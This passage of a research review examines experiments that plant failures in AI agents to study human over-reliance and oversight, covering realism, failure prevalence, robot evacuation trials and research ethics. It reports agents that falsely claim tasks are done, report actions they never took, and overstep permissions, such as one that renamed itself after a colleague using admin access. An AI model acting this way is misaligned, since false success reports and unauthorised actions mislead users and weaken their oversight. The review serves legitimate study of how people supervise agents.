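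These explanations rest mostly on comparisons between experiments that differed in task, agent and participants. A direct test would show two groups the same number of failures and successes, with the failures following a pattern for one group and scattered for the other. It would then give both groups new cases on both sides of the error boundary, once on the same day and again some weeks later. The experiments with spacecraft, questions and policy updates all tested people in the same session as the failures, so none measured an effect lasting longer than about two hours.

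## Whether planted failures resemble real ones

Learning to catch planted failures in a study helps people catch an agent's natural failures at work only if the two look alike to the person checking. Planted failures may be of a kind that real agents rarely produce, or be easier or harder to notice. They may also follow a neater rule, as with Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line agent, which failed on every object of one type. Hesitation, low stated confidence or odd intermediate steps can precede a real mistake, and people may treat them as warnings. These signs may be missing if a researcher plants a failure by changing only the final answer of a successful run.

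Some natural failures are so odd that a researcher would be unlikely to think of them. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

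### Failed runs that end in a claim of success

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, ran an agent on 361 tasks in ordinary desktop software, such as a browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. It fully completed 290. In the 71 failures, the agent claimed the task was done 64 times, ran out of steps six times, and was stopped by a content filter once. It never reported a failure. In 61 of the 64 false claims, it mentioned no obstacle.

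Anyone who believed all of the agent's claims of completion would have been wrong 64 times in 331 (19%). Dissanayake and colleagues' silent failures match this pattern well, but their visible failures match it poorly because a comment in the code named the problem. The simulated AI in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game also gave more warning than this agent, since it usually stated lower confidence when it was wrong. Kumar and colleagues found that the probabilities their model assigned to its own words gave no information about failure beyond that given by the length of the run, although such probabilities are not the same as stated confidence.

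Many failed runs contained signs of trouble before the final claim. In one, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in circles" and later declared the task done. The researchers searched the agent's reasoning for 16 patterns of this sort and found at least one in 59 of the 71 failures and 131 of the 290 successes. Runs with such a phrase failed 31% of the time, compared with 7% for runs without one. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, which gave these phrases more chances to appear.

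By these figures, if researchers made failures by corrupting the results of randomly chosen successful runs, about 45% of these planted failures would contain a sign of struggle, compared with 83% of natural ones. A user who checks the work whenever the agent seems to struggle would have a reason to check most natural failures but fewer than half of the planted ones, so the study would underrate that user. The difference matters less if the interface hides the agent's reasoning.

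Edited successes are a better substitute for what Kumar and colleagues call fast quiet failures. Their monitor raised an alarm when the agent's behaviour looked unusual, for example when it kept repeating itself. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but none on media-player and document tasks, where failed runs typically ended quickly with a confident, incorrect claim. In one document task, the agent correctly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about the formatting.

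Changing only the final answer also puts the error unusually late in the run. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs from two public collections, in which several agents worked together. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through, and later steps built on it. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 60 of those the agents either never mentioned the evidence or acknowledged it and carried on. A language model labelled the runs using a written protocol, and no human checked the labels, so the exact shares are uncertain.

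Researchers can imitate this pattern by planting an error early and letting the agent continue, as when an experimenter gives a robot a faulty camera. The steps in the record then lead naturally to the wrong result. But the agent may notice the error and recover, so researchers have to check every run and discard those that succeed.

### Failures in how the agent does the work

Users complain about more than wrong results. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to find 6,623 instances in which an agent had departed from a user's expectations of how it should do the work. They sorted these into 23 categories. The table lists the five largest, with a way a researcher could plant each.

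| What users reported | Share of reports | A way to plant it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran on without making progress | 15.4% | Replay a run that stalled |
| It ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% | Edit good work so that it breaks one instruction |
| It departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% | Override a step after the participant approves the plan |
| It reported actions it had not taken | 10.3% | Undo one action and leave the report unchanged |
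| It used far more resources than the task needed | 9.1% | Replace an efficient method with a wasteful one |

Mittal and colleagues left out failures of pure ability, such as not solving a coding problem, so these shares don't measure how common wrong answers are. They show how much a study misses if it plants only wrong answers. For example, an agent can produce the correct result and still delete a file it had no permission to touch. If a participant accepts that result, a score based on the result alone would count this as appropriate reliance.

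The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate written scenarios. Users tended to expect the failure categories they rated as more severe, such as bypassing a security control, to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The researchers did not test whether users would have noticed the failures. If the users are right, a study that plants mild, conspicuous failures will overstate how well people supervise agents when the stakes are high.

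Researchers cannot tell which failures are common from what users remember unprompted or from public complaints. Before seeing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure of this kind, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Once they had read the scenarios, at least one user recognised each category from experience. Thirteen of 16 had met an agent that flattered or apologised too much, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. How often a category appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many of these users had experienced it (0.03).

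### Natural errors in a planned mix

In all three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a web-browsing agent made the mistakes itself, and nobody wrote or inserted them. Participants in the first study used the agent live. In the other two, they judged recorded runs chosen by the researchers, from GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. Each set in the third study had two correct results and two incorrect ones. The recorded errors count as planted because the researchers selected them and knew where they were.

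The display's annotations were also artificial, because the researchers wrote them by hand to stand in for a system that would generate them. The annotations followed the agent's account even when it was false, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display marked it as met. This kept the false claims that make natural failures hard to catch. But a real system might write worse annotations than the researchers did.

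The live errors were the kinds users report. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

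When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the second study, participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers when they saw the process as a flowchart, and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The displays came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a planted error may be too easy to catch if an implausible step leads up to it.

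Natural errors were also hard to classify. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants disagreed about which to use. During the second study, the researchers realised that "insufficient information" was a valid verdict on several results. One participant in the first study received five of six recipes and called that "probably good enough". Bansal and colleagues assume in their function *f* that an output is either correct or incorrect for every user, but here each user would need a separate *f*. Planting a clear-cut error avoids this problem, but participants then never have to decide what counts as an error.

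### The dispute over software mutants

Software researchers have debated for decades whether artificial faults can stand in for real ones. They make small deliberate changes to programs to create mutants, which inspired Dodge and colleagues' mutant agents. This method assumes that programmers usually write nearly correct code, in which case a small change should resemble a real mistake.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, examined 357 real faults in five Java programs. For each fault, they took a set of tests that missed it and added or strengthened one test so that the set caught it. They counted the fault as coupled to mutants if the improved set also caught more mutants, which happened for 73% of the faults. Of the other 95 faults, 32 would have needed stronger or new kinds of mutation, and 63 resembled no mutation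 the researchers could suggest. Sets of tests that caught more mutants were also more likely to catch the real fault.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, objected that a larger set of tests catches more mutants and more real faults simply because it contains more tests. Among sets of the same size, they found only a weak correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults. The sets that caught the most mutants still found significantly more real faults than random sets of equal size. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so an average over all mutants was mostly noise.

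Findings also differ on which kind of fault is harder to detect. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, while faults that people had seeded by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, found that mutants were easier to detect than real bugs. Twelve language models reviewed two versions of each of 42 hardware designs, one with a bug that another language model had made by accident and one with a mutation. The reviewing models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). Mahmud suggests this is because a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a language model's bug sits in code generated to look right.

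How researchers make a fault therefore seems to matter more than whether it is artificial. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), language models wrote the faults, and 65 of these faults got past an extended set of tests. Nine did not change what the program did, but 49 were serious bugs that appeared only in unusual cases. Language models can evidently write faults that are hard for tests to catch, but this result doesn't show whether people would miss them too.

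The closest evidence for altered agents comes from Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*. They compared artificial faults with 86 real ones in neural networks. Some of the artificial faults changed the training data or program. Others altered the finished network, for example by adding random noise to its weights, as Dodge and colleagues did. For 56 of the 86 real faults, the changes made before training were the better match, in that inputs that exposed the artificial fault were more likely to expose the real one. (The researchers counted ties in favour of these changes.)

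This suggests that an agent with a changed reward or restricted training will fail more realistically than one with noisy weights. It will also take longer to make, since an earlier study that Ahmed and colleagues cite found that altering a finished network cut the time by a factor of about 150. They tested networks that make predictions, and agents that act over many steps might behave differently.

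Researchers can test realism the same way in studies of people, by seeing whether participants who catch planted failures also catch natural ones. Papadakis and colleagues' objection applies here too, because someone who spends longer checking will probably catch more of both. A correlation across participants could therefore reflect effort rather than a resemblance between the two kinds of failure, so researchers should compare people who spent about the same time checking.

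The 73% figure does not apply here, because a confident summary may reassure a person but does not change the result of a software test. The assumption that faulty work is nearly correct is also doubtful for agents that plan their own work. No small edit to a successful run would produce an agent that renames itself after the colleague it is looking for.

### Why the mix need not be natural

A study can test how people respond to one kind of failure without reproducing how often that kind occurs. If participants missed 60% of false claims of completion and 10% of runs that visibly stop short, they would miss 35% of failures overall in a study that planted equal numbers of each. In the computer-use study, 64 of 71 failures were false claims, and with that mix the same people would miss 55%. Researchers can calculate the overall rate for any mix afterwards if they report each kind separately.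 The result is only accurate if people catch a given failure equally often when it is rare and when it is common, which may not be true.

Unrealistic failures are also less of a problem when researchers compare two interfaces on the same failures. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) similarly argues that the weak correlation between mutants and real faults has different implications for experiments that keep the mutants and the number of tests fixed and vary only one part of the test design. But an interface may help only with artificial failures, and this may be true of Wu and colleagues' explanations of overridden actions.

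The defence therefore works better for how often failures occur than for what they are like. Reweighting corrects the mix of kinds, but it can't correct for planted failures being easier to notice than natural ones of the same kind. Mahmud compared real and artificial bugs in the same designs, and reviewers still missed the real ones three times as often.

### Making planted failures more realistic

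The most direct remedy is to take failures from an agent's logs. This preserves the false claims and the signs of struggle, but the logs may mostly record failures that somebody noticed. To find the unnoticed ones, researchers have to check runs that appeared to succeed. Kumar and colleagues could count every failure because their benchmark scored every run automatically, but most real work has no such scoring.

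Logs can also contain failures that the agent didn't cause. Wang and colleagues found that a content filter had crashed 26 of the 58 failed runs in one set. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Mahmud removed six supposed bugs that were side effects of the simulator. These had accounted for half of all the bugs that reviewers seemed to miss. Without such checks, a study could count people as over-reliant for accepting correct work.

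Researchers can instead write new failures based on logged ones. For each category, Mittal and colleagues gave a language model 10 to 15 real reports, had it write three short scenarios, and reviewed the results. The new failures may not closely match the originals, however. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) reports that some faults a language model had written to imitate past ones matched only the general type of fault, not the specific case. Someone therefore has to compare each new failure with its original.

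Another check is to mix planted and natural failures and ask experts to tell them apart. If ten experts judge 20 failures each, half of them planted, a combined score within about seven percentage points of 50% is consistent with guessing. Experts who do better can explain how they recognized the planted ones.

Even when the score is near 50%, participants may catch planted failures more or less often than real ones, because the experts know that every case is a failure and participants have to discover that for themselves. Experts' time is also expensive, and agents' records can be very long. Wang and colleagues dropped seven records of more than 200,000 characters because nobody could read them in one pass.

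Researchers can test directly whether planted failures resemble natural ones by putting both in the same study. As in Mahmud's comparison, each task would have a planted and a natural failure, but each participant would see only one of them. The study would also include successful runs.

The main difficulty is the number of participants needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between miss rates of 50% and 60%, researchers need nearly 400 decisions on each kind of failure. If each participant sees two failures, as in the silent part of Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the study needs nearly 400 people, and that experiment had 36. Mahmud could collect 504 decisions on each kind because the reviewers were language models.

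Even planted failures that match real ones well can become outdated. In Mittal and colleagues' data, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of reports to 21% in about 18 months, while complaints about wasted resources and runs that didn't stop properly became more common. The signs of failure can also change. When Kumar and colleagues applied their monitor to runs planned by a stronger model, its false alarm rate tripled.

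Repeating a whole study for every new model would be expensive. Researchers can instead collect a small sample of the new model's natural failures and have experts compare them with the planted ones. If the planted failures no longer resemble the natural ones, researchers can write new failures and run the study again, keeping some of the old ones. If people do as well as before on the old failures but worse on the new ones, the difference probably comes from the failures rather than the people.

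## Whether the study itself changes how people rely

People may respond differently to a planted failure than to an identical natural one because they encounter it in a study. They may see more failures in an hour than they would in a month of ordinary use. They may also suspect they are being tested, and they usually lose little by accepting a mistake. Some of these conditions make people more careful and others make them less careful, so researchers can't assume that participants are more careful than usual overall.

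### When failures are rare

In the 2026 coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, two-thirds of the tasks began with flawed code. An agent that people choose to keep using presumably fails far less often, and research on visual search suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when a target was present 50% of the time, 16% when it was present 10% of the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time.

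*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The comparisons were between searches with targets on 40–60% of trials and searches with targets on 1–30%. When targets were rare, people were much more willing to answer that no target was there, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items (sensitivity) did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the largest shifts came from small studies, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

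Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks and fails on 10. If people accepted 60% of failures in the laboratory, about the share of silent failures accepted in the coding study, a researcher would predict that they will accept 6 of the 10. If people instead accept 90% because failures are rarer, they will accept 9 and catch 1 instead of 4.

This doesn't necessarily mean they have become careless. Suppose people in the laboratory also accept 90% of right outputs. If the rarity of failures makes them more willing to accept outputs without changing how well they tell right outputs from failures, then when they accept 90% of failures they also accept about 99% of right outputs. The table compares the two ways of behaving at the failure rates of the example and the coding study.

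| In 1,000 tasks | Failures accepted | Right outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **10 failures** | | |
| Strict (accepts 60% of failures) | 6 | 99 |
| Lenient (accepts 90% of failures) | 9 | 10 |
| **667 failures** | | |
| Strict | 400 | 33 |
| Lenient | 600 | 3 |

With 10 failures, a lenient user accepts three more of them than a strict user but rejects 89 fewer correct outputs. Being strict is better only if accepting a failure is about 30 times as harmful as rejecting a correct output. With 667 failures, being strict is better even if the two mistakes are equally harmful. So the same person could sensibly be strict in the study and lenient at work.

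The 90% is only an illustration. Most of these searches take seconds, while checking code takes minutes and some reasoning. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but users of an agent seldom get such prompt feedback. On the other hand, a user who accepts a silent failure counts it as a success. If an agent fails 10 of 1,000 tasks and the user catches only one failure, the user will think it fails 0.1% of the time instead of 1%.

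Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people got no feedback as they sorted items that varied by degree. As one category became rarer, people widened it to include items they had left out before. A user whose agent seldom makes serious mistakes might likewise start rejecting code that is merely clumsy.

Planted failures can also help people catch natural ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. For some students, the researchers added 50 displays that all contained a T, and revealed it after each answer. This raised the share of displays with a T to 25%, and these students found more of the Ts in the original 250 displays.

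Later experiments suggested that the extra displays worked by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit depended on how often the extra target matched the real one. If the same holds for agents, a study with many planted refund errors will overstate how well people notice natural refund errors, and may do little to help them notice anything else.

### Suspicion and disclosure

After seeing the results of the first round, one participant in the coding study thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly in the second. Such suspicion may explain some of the group's improvement between rounds, and people would have less reason to feel it at work. Another participant put in less effort because the tasks "felt low stakes". Suspicion makes people look better at catching failures than they usually are, while low effort makes them look worse, and nobody knows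 which effect was stronger.

Telling people about the planted failures replaces suspicion with knowledge, but it also changes what the study measures. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025) asked people to direct a simulated self-driving car through a city. At each intersection, an agent recommended a direction and gave a reason. About 30% of the time, it recommended the opposite of the best direction and gave an irrelevant reason, such as one about the weather or the radio.

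Silva and colleagues warned participants in a briefing script that the agent "is not perfect and will sometimes make mistakes". They also told participants that if the agent's reason involved anything other than the route and its obstacles, the recommendation was wrong and they should do the opposite. The script suited the study's purpose, which was to find out whether people could apply this rule more easily to sentences, highlighted images or decision trees. But participants who rejected a bad recommendation had used a rule supplied by the researchers, which an ordinary passenger would have had to discover.

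Even with the rule, people made mistakes. Some recognised that a recommendation was wrong but followed it anyway because it matched the choice they already preferred. Others found a shortcut that existed only in the study. The first experiment used six different sentences as explanations, and a few participants found it easier to memorise the correct ones than to apply the rule. The researchers raised the number to 47 for the second experiment. They also stopped the clock while participants decided, so that careful checking carried no penalty.

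A researcher can disclose less than this, for instance only that the agent may make mistakes, which resembles the notices on many AI products. Saying nothing isn't necessarily more realistic. Jessica Hullman argues that people bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to real life, and that each participant fills in whatever the researcher leaves out. One participant may assume that a university would only test a good agent, while another may assume that nobody would run the study unless the agent failed often. They may then make different decisions even if their judgment is equally good.

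Telling all participants the failure rate saves them from guessing it. However, people who hear that an agent fails on two tasks in three will probably check every task, so disclosure works best when the rate is close to a real agent's.

### Robots in simulated and physical evacuations

What people believe they could lose also affects how they treat an agent that has failed. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people find their way out of two simulated buildings online, with the option of following a robot. The analysis covered people who followed the robot in the first building. The robot led a third of them straight to the exit, took a third on a long detour and left the rest in a corner with no exit in sight. Everyone then chose whether to use it in the second building.

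The researchers ran two versions of the experiment, each with 90 such people. Only one version offered a bonus, which was $1 per building and began to shrink after 30 seconds. The researchers asked participants to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would survive only if they got out in time.

| Used the robot again | Bonus version | Emergency version |
|---|---|---|
| After it succeeded | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
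| After it failed | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

A failure cut self-reported trust by 53% in both versions, but most people in the bonus version kept using the robot. Twenty of them did so without trusting it, and 12 of those 20 said they were curious. Using a robot out of curiosity just after it has failed is harmless in an online maze, and people are much less likely to do it in a fire. Robinette and colleagues concluded that money may be a flawed way to create risk in such research. But the emergency version also had a different robot, timer and instructions, so the kind of stake may not explain the whole difference.

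The choice of failures may also have made people look less reliant. After pilot tests, the researchers dropped failures that participants were slow to recognise. In one, the robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Such a failure is impractical in a short online study, but leaving it out removes a case in which people rely on the robot for too long.

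An earlier physical experiment gave a very different result. In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers, who did not know the study's real purpose, followed a robot to a conference room to fill in a survey. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through.

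Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) found in the main experiment of *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants followed the robot, although half had watched it perform poorly minutes before. Those 13 are a small group, but since all of them followed, the true rate is unlikely to be below about 79% (at 95% confidence). In the simulated emergency, by contrast, only about half used the robot again after a failure.

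The other volunteers took part in exploratory variations, such as one in which the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it, and three left through the marked exit.

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The simulation also made the decision more deliberate, because it asked people directly whether they wanted the robot and showed them beforehand what they could lose with a bad one. People online had seen the robot fail at the task it was about to repeat, while the volunteers had seen it do a harmless errand badly.

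Even with the smoke, the volunteers may not have behaved as they would in a real fire. They knew they were in a study, and may have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into danger. But from the simulated emergency alone, a researcher would have expected a single failure to turn about half of people away from the robot, and in the physical building it didn't turn anyone away.

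### Stand-in tasks

Researchers often ask participants to predict what an agent will do, because this is quicker than testing whether they can work with it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared the two kinds of test. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether each meal's fat content was above a given percentage. It was right about 18 of them. For half the meals, it showed four similar meals as an explanation, and for the other half, it listed the ingredients it had recognised.

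In the stand-in task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations.

| | Stand-in task | Actual task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted that AI more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI erred: similar meals | 40% | 63% |
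| Correct when the AI erred: ingredient lists | 41% | 48% |

Nothing in the stand-in task suggested that showing similar meals would help people catch the AI's errors. In the actual task it did, by 15 percentage points, yet most people preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. A designer who relied on the stand-in task would have thought the choice of explanation didn't affect accuracy, while one who relied on trust ratings from the actual task would have chosen to list ingredients, even though people accepted more wrong advice with that explanation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

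They think the reversal comes from attention, because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but people judging a meal can skip it and take the advice. The same concern applies to any planted-failure study that tells participants to look for faults, as Wu and colleagues did with developers of driving agents.

Asking people to think aloud may change what they do. Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people, mainly graduate students, do the actual task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the stand-in task. The researchers suspect that describing their thoughts made participants study the explanations more closely. The sample is too small and narrow to settle the matter, but the result is a reason to leave interviews until the end.

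### Consent, debriefing and harm

Agreeing to test an AI assistant does not mean agreeing to receive false information, but telling participants in advance which answers are false would defeat the purpose of the study. Researchers can instead tell participants before they start that the agent may be wrong and that they will learn some details only afterwards, and ask them to consent to this.

Some deceptions leave participants no worse off. In the bonus version of the evacuation study, people thought their pay depended on their speed. But the researchers paid everyone the full $2, because each person's speed depended largely on which robot they got.

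A debriefing should identify every planted error and give the correct information. Otherwise, someone who planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that gave false admission prices may go on believing them. False medical advice could be dangerous, so the correction can't wait until the whole study is over. But participants who learn that the errors were planted may tell others who have yet to take part, especially if they are all students at one university. Rotating the failures also limits this problem, because a warning about task 4 is of little use to someone whose agent fails on task 9.

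People may also keep distrusting a real product for mistakes it never made. In the 2023 betting game by Dhuliawala and colleagues, five confident errors lowered people's bets for the rest of the session. An explanation might have restored their confidence, but the experiment didn't test this. Researchers can reduce the risk by giving the agent an invented name and showing participants how the unaltered version performs. People who saw only its successes also need this, since they may leave trusting it too much.

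A planted error must not be able to harm anyone outside the study. A researcher who gave a doctor wrong advice about a real patient would be relying on the doctor to catch it. It is safer to make up the whole case. Becker and colleagues describe how airports do this by projecting fictitious weapons onto X-ray images of travellers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was fictitious, and if the screener misses it, nothing dangerous gets on the plane. Similarly, researchers can plant a defect in a separate copy of a program and make sure nobody can release that copy.

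Physical danger sets a tighter limit on what a study can stage. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), by researchers who had used the smoke machines, describes how hard it is to stage an emergency that is convincing, endangers nobody and satisfies an ethics board. The researchers were therefore developing a virtual-reality version, which is safer but brings back the question of whether people in a simulation behave as they would in a real building.

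### Bringing studies closer to ordinary use

The most direct remedy is to plant failures in people's ordinary work, rarely enough that they don't notice a change. Radiologists have shown that this is possible. Screening in North America finds breast cancer in only three or four of every 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 cases in a study session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the study session.

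The session had a different proportion of cancers from normal work, but the radiologists also knew that they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. The effect of prevalence therefore can't be separated from the effects of those other differences. But the combined difference is what matters for judging how well a laboratory result predicts performance at work.

A company could do the same with an agent's work by adding a few flawed items to its reviewers' queue and making sure those items are blocked from release. It could tell reviewers to expect flawed items without saying when. The company would have to choose between measuring its reviewers and helping them. Frequent planted failures may keep reviewers alert, as the extra displays did for Becker and colleagues' students, but the catch rate will then overstate how well reviewers would do without the planted failures.

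Long laboratory sessions with few failures are another option if each task is short. At a failure rate of 1%, a participant must do 200 tasks to see two failures. This takes about 33 minutes if each task is to approve or reject a command in ten seconds, but 20 hours if each task is to check a function in six minutes.

For longer tasks, researchers can vary how often the agent fails and compare whether people accept the same failure on the last task. One group might see the agent fail on 25 of 50 tasks, including the last, while another sees it fail only on the last. If 60% of the first group and 90% of the second would accept that last failure, about 32 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Groups with failure rates in between would show how quickly acceptance changes as failures become rarer.

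Incentives help only somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, a study of visual search, reports that rewards weakened the prevalence effect, especially when they were unequal. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had more influence on how people searched. A study of agents should at least make participants give something up when they check, since people at work have to weigh the time checking takes against the mistake it might prevent.

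Researchers can also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about and when they began to suspect that the errors were deliberate. They should ask before the debriefing and without suggesting the answer. Catching a failure is itself a reason for suspicion, so excluding everyone who was suspicious can inflate the acceptance rate. Suppose 60 of 100 people accept a failure and 40 catch it, and that five of the 60 and 20 of the 40 suspected a trick. Excluding those 25 people raises the acceptance rate from 60% to 73% (55 of 75), largely because this removes half of the people who caught the failure. Researchers should report the rate both with and without the suspicious participants.

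Researchers should also report the agent's failure rate with every result. Readers can better judge a result such as "Participants accepted 61% of silent failures" if they also know that the agent failed on two tasks in three. Without that rate, the result sounds like a fact about programmers.
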